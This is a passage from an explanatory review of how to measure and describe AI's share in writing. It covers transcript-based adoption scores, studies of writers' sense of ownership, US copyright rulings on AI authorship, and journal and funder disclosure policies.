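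Amin and colleagues accept that estimates can still be accurate on average if people's working habits are stable. Suppose that 1,000 writers have transcripts like the one above, and screen recordings show that 95% of them composed the paragraph themselves. The human share is 0.40 for those writers and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. As an estimate for each writer, 0.38 is 0.02 too low for 950 of them and 0.38 too high for the other 50.

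This is good enough for comparing groups of writers, but it is weaker evidence for a teacher judging one student's transcript. The 95% may also fall once students learn that pasting in outside text makes their work look more like their own. Amin and colleagues advise against treating transcript-only scores as decisive evidence about an individual, and say that anyone who uses them needs an appeal process.

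### Feeling that a text is one's own

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. After the writing tasks, Jo and Raghavan asked participants how they had used the chatbot. Many, including people with high adoption scores, said they had given the text their own voice. These high adopters had often made only small changes to the chatbot's drafts. Jo and Raghavan report that they still felt ownership and satisfaction, perhaps because they had been free to use the tool as they liked. This finding comes from written comments, without counts or a rating scale, so it doesn't show how common the feeling was.

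In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) measured ownership on a scale from 1 to 7. Their 176 participants wrote an email unaided, a proposal with sentence-by-sentence AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach. Ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. Some of this difference may be due to the type of document, because nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter without AI.

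Another comparison in the same experiment avoids this problem. Half the participants received suggestions adapted to a sample of their own writing. They took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI than the other half did, yet rated their ownership about 0.43 points higher. Anyone who treated a higher adoption score as a sign of lower ownership would have wrongly concluded that adapting the suggestions reduced ownership.

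A small pilot study, *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned 24 students to write a short essay with no chatbot, limited access (at most three prompts, with replies of no more than 100 words) or unlimited access. They then asked the students whether they would submit the essay as their own independent work.

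| Access | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (8 students) | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Unlimited (8 students) | 25% | 75% | 0% |

With eight students in each group, the difference is five students against two. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives p = 0.31, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The only student who refused outright had limited access.

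The groups differed in the chatbot's instructions as well as the amount of access, since the limited chatbot was instructed to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas. Essays in the unlimited group were more similar to the chatbot's replies (0.55 against 0.44 on an embedding measure), but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Answers to the question may also reflect caution as well as ownership, because a student may feel that an essay is theirs and still hesitate to submit it because of the university's rules. Christenson and colleagues add that some students may have lacked confidence in what they wrote.

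### Authorship in copyright law

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so wording matters more to copyright than to the question of who supplied the content. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that providing prompts does not by itself make a person the author of the output. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) summarises the Office's test as sufficient human authorship and control over the expression.

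American courts have since confirmed that a machine cannot be an author. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image and listed his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a district judge upheld the refusal in 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court Denies Artificial Intelligence Authorship Claim for Artwork Copyright*). A federal appeals court affirmed the decision in March 2025, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

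Thaler claimed no creative contribution of his own, so his case left open how much a person has to contribute. *Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question. Allen used more than 600 prompts to produce an image with the program Midjourney, and the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it. The Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that supplying ideas through prompts and choosing among the results did not make Allen the author, "regardless of the amount of effort."

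The case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes a second lawsuit against the Office, *Suryast v. Perlmutter*, filed that month. Both disputes concern images, but a ruling on prompts would probably matter for text too.

By the Office's reasoning, the letter writer is probably not the author of the 140 words the chatbot composed, even though every point in them came from the notes. The model isn't their author either, so in copyright terms "the model wrote 70%" may mean that 70% of the letter has no author. The story writer has a much better claim to authorship because they composed every sentence. That claim may not cover the plot, since the chatbot supplied it and a sufficiently detailed plot can count as expression.

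An adoption score is more relevant to authorship than to the other questions, because it can help identify which sentences a person composed. But neither the Copyright Office nor the courts have drawn a clear line for how much human contribution copyright requires (Mayer Brown, 2026), so no score can serve as a cutoff for whether a text qualifies.

### Institutional rules and reports by type of contribution

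Journals and research funders, whose policies Xexéo reviews, define authorship mainly by responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The Association for Computing Machinery requires an author to be an identifiable person who made a substantial intellectual contribution and is accountable for the result. It allows AI-generated content if the authors fully disclose it.

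Under rules of this kind, a model cannot be an author and the writer must disclose using it, whatever the adoption score. Brazil's national research council, the CNPq, adopted a policy in March 2026 that requires researchers to declare any use of generative AI, naming the tool and what they used it for. If the two invented writers were covered by this policy, both would have to declare their use, including the one whose score is near zero. The letter writer would also risk breaking the policy's ban on presenting AI-produced content as human work.

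Xexéo argues that most such policies require disclosure but don't provide the vocabulary for it. "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" could mean that a chatbot corrected the spelling or that it devised the argument. Xexéo proposes that authors describe the AI's role under three headings, Form, Generation and Evaluation, and add Intent, Control and Traceability where more detail is useful. They can do this for a whole document or for a single paragraph.

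Separate headings can describe combinations of human and model work that a percentage cannot. Xexéo mentions text that a model generated over a long conversation under close human control, which resembles the library letter, and conceptual help that leaves no copied sentence, which fits the lighthouse story. A score near 0.70 or near 0 would not show the human control or the conceptual help.

The proposal is a position paper, and its worked example is how the paper itself was produced, so it offers no evidence that different authors would describe the same paragraph the same way. More detailed forms also take longer to fill in. Xexéo cites Resnik and Hosseini, who argue that disclosure should depend on whether the AI use was intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work.

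The descriptions also depend on the author's honesty, which an adoption score could help check. If an author declares that a chatbot supplied only ideas, a 40-word match that appears first in a reply is good evidence against the declaration. However, no score based on matching words can confirm a declaration that the chatbot supplied only wording.
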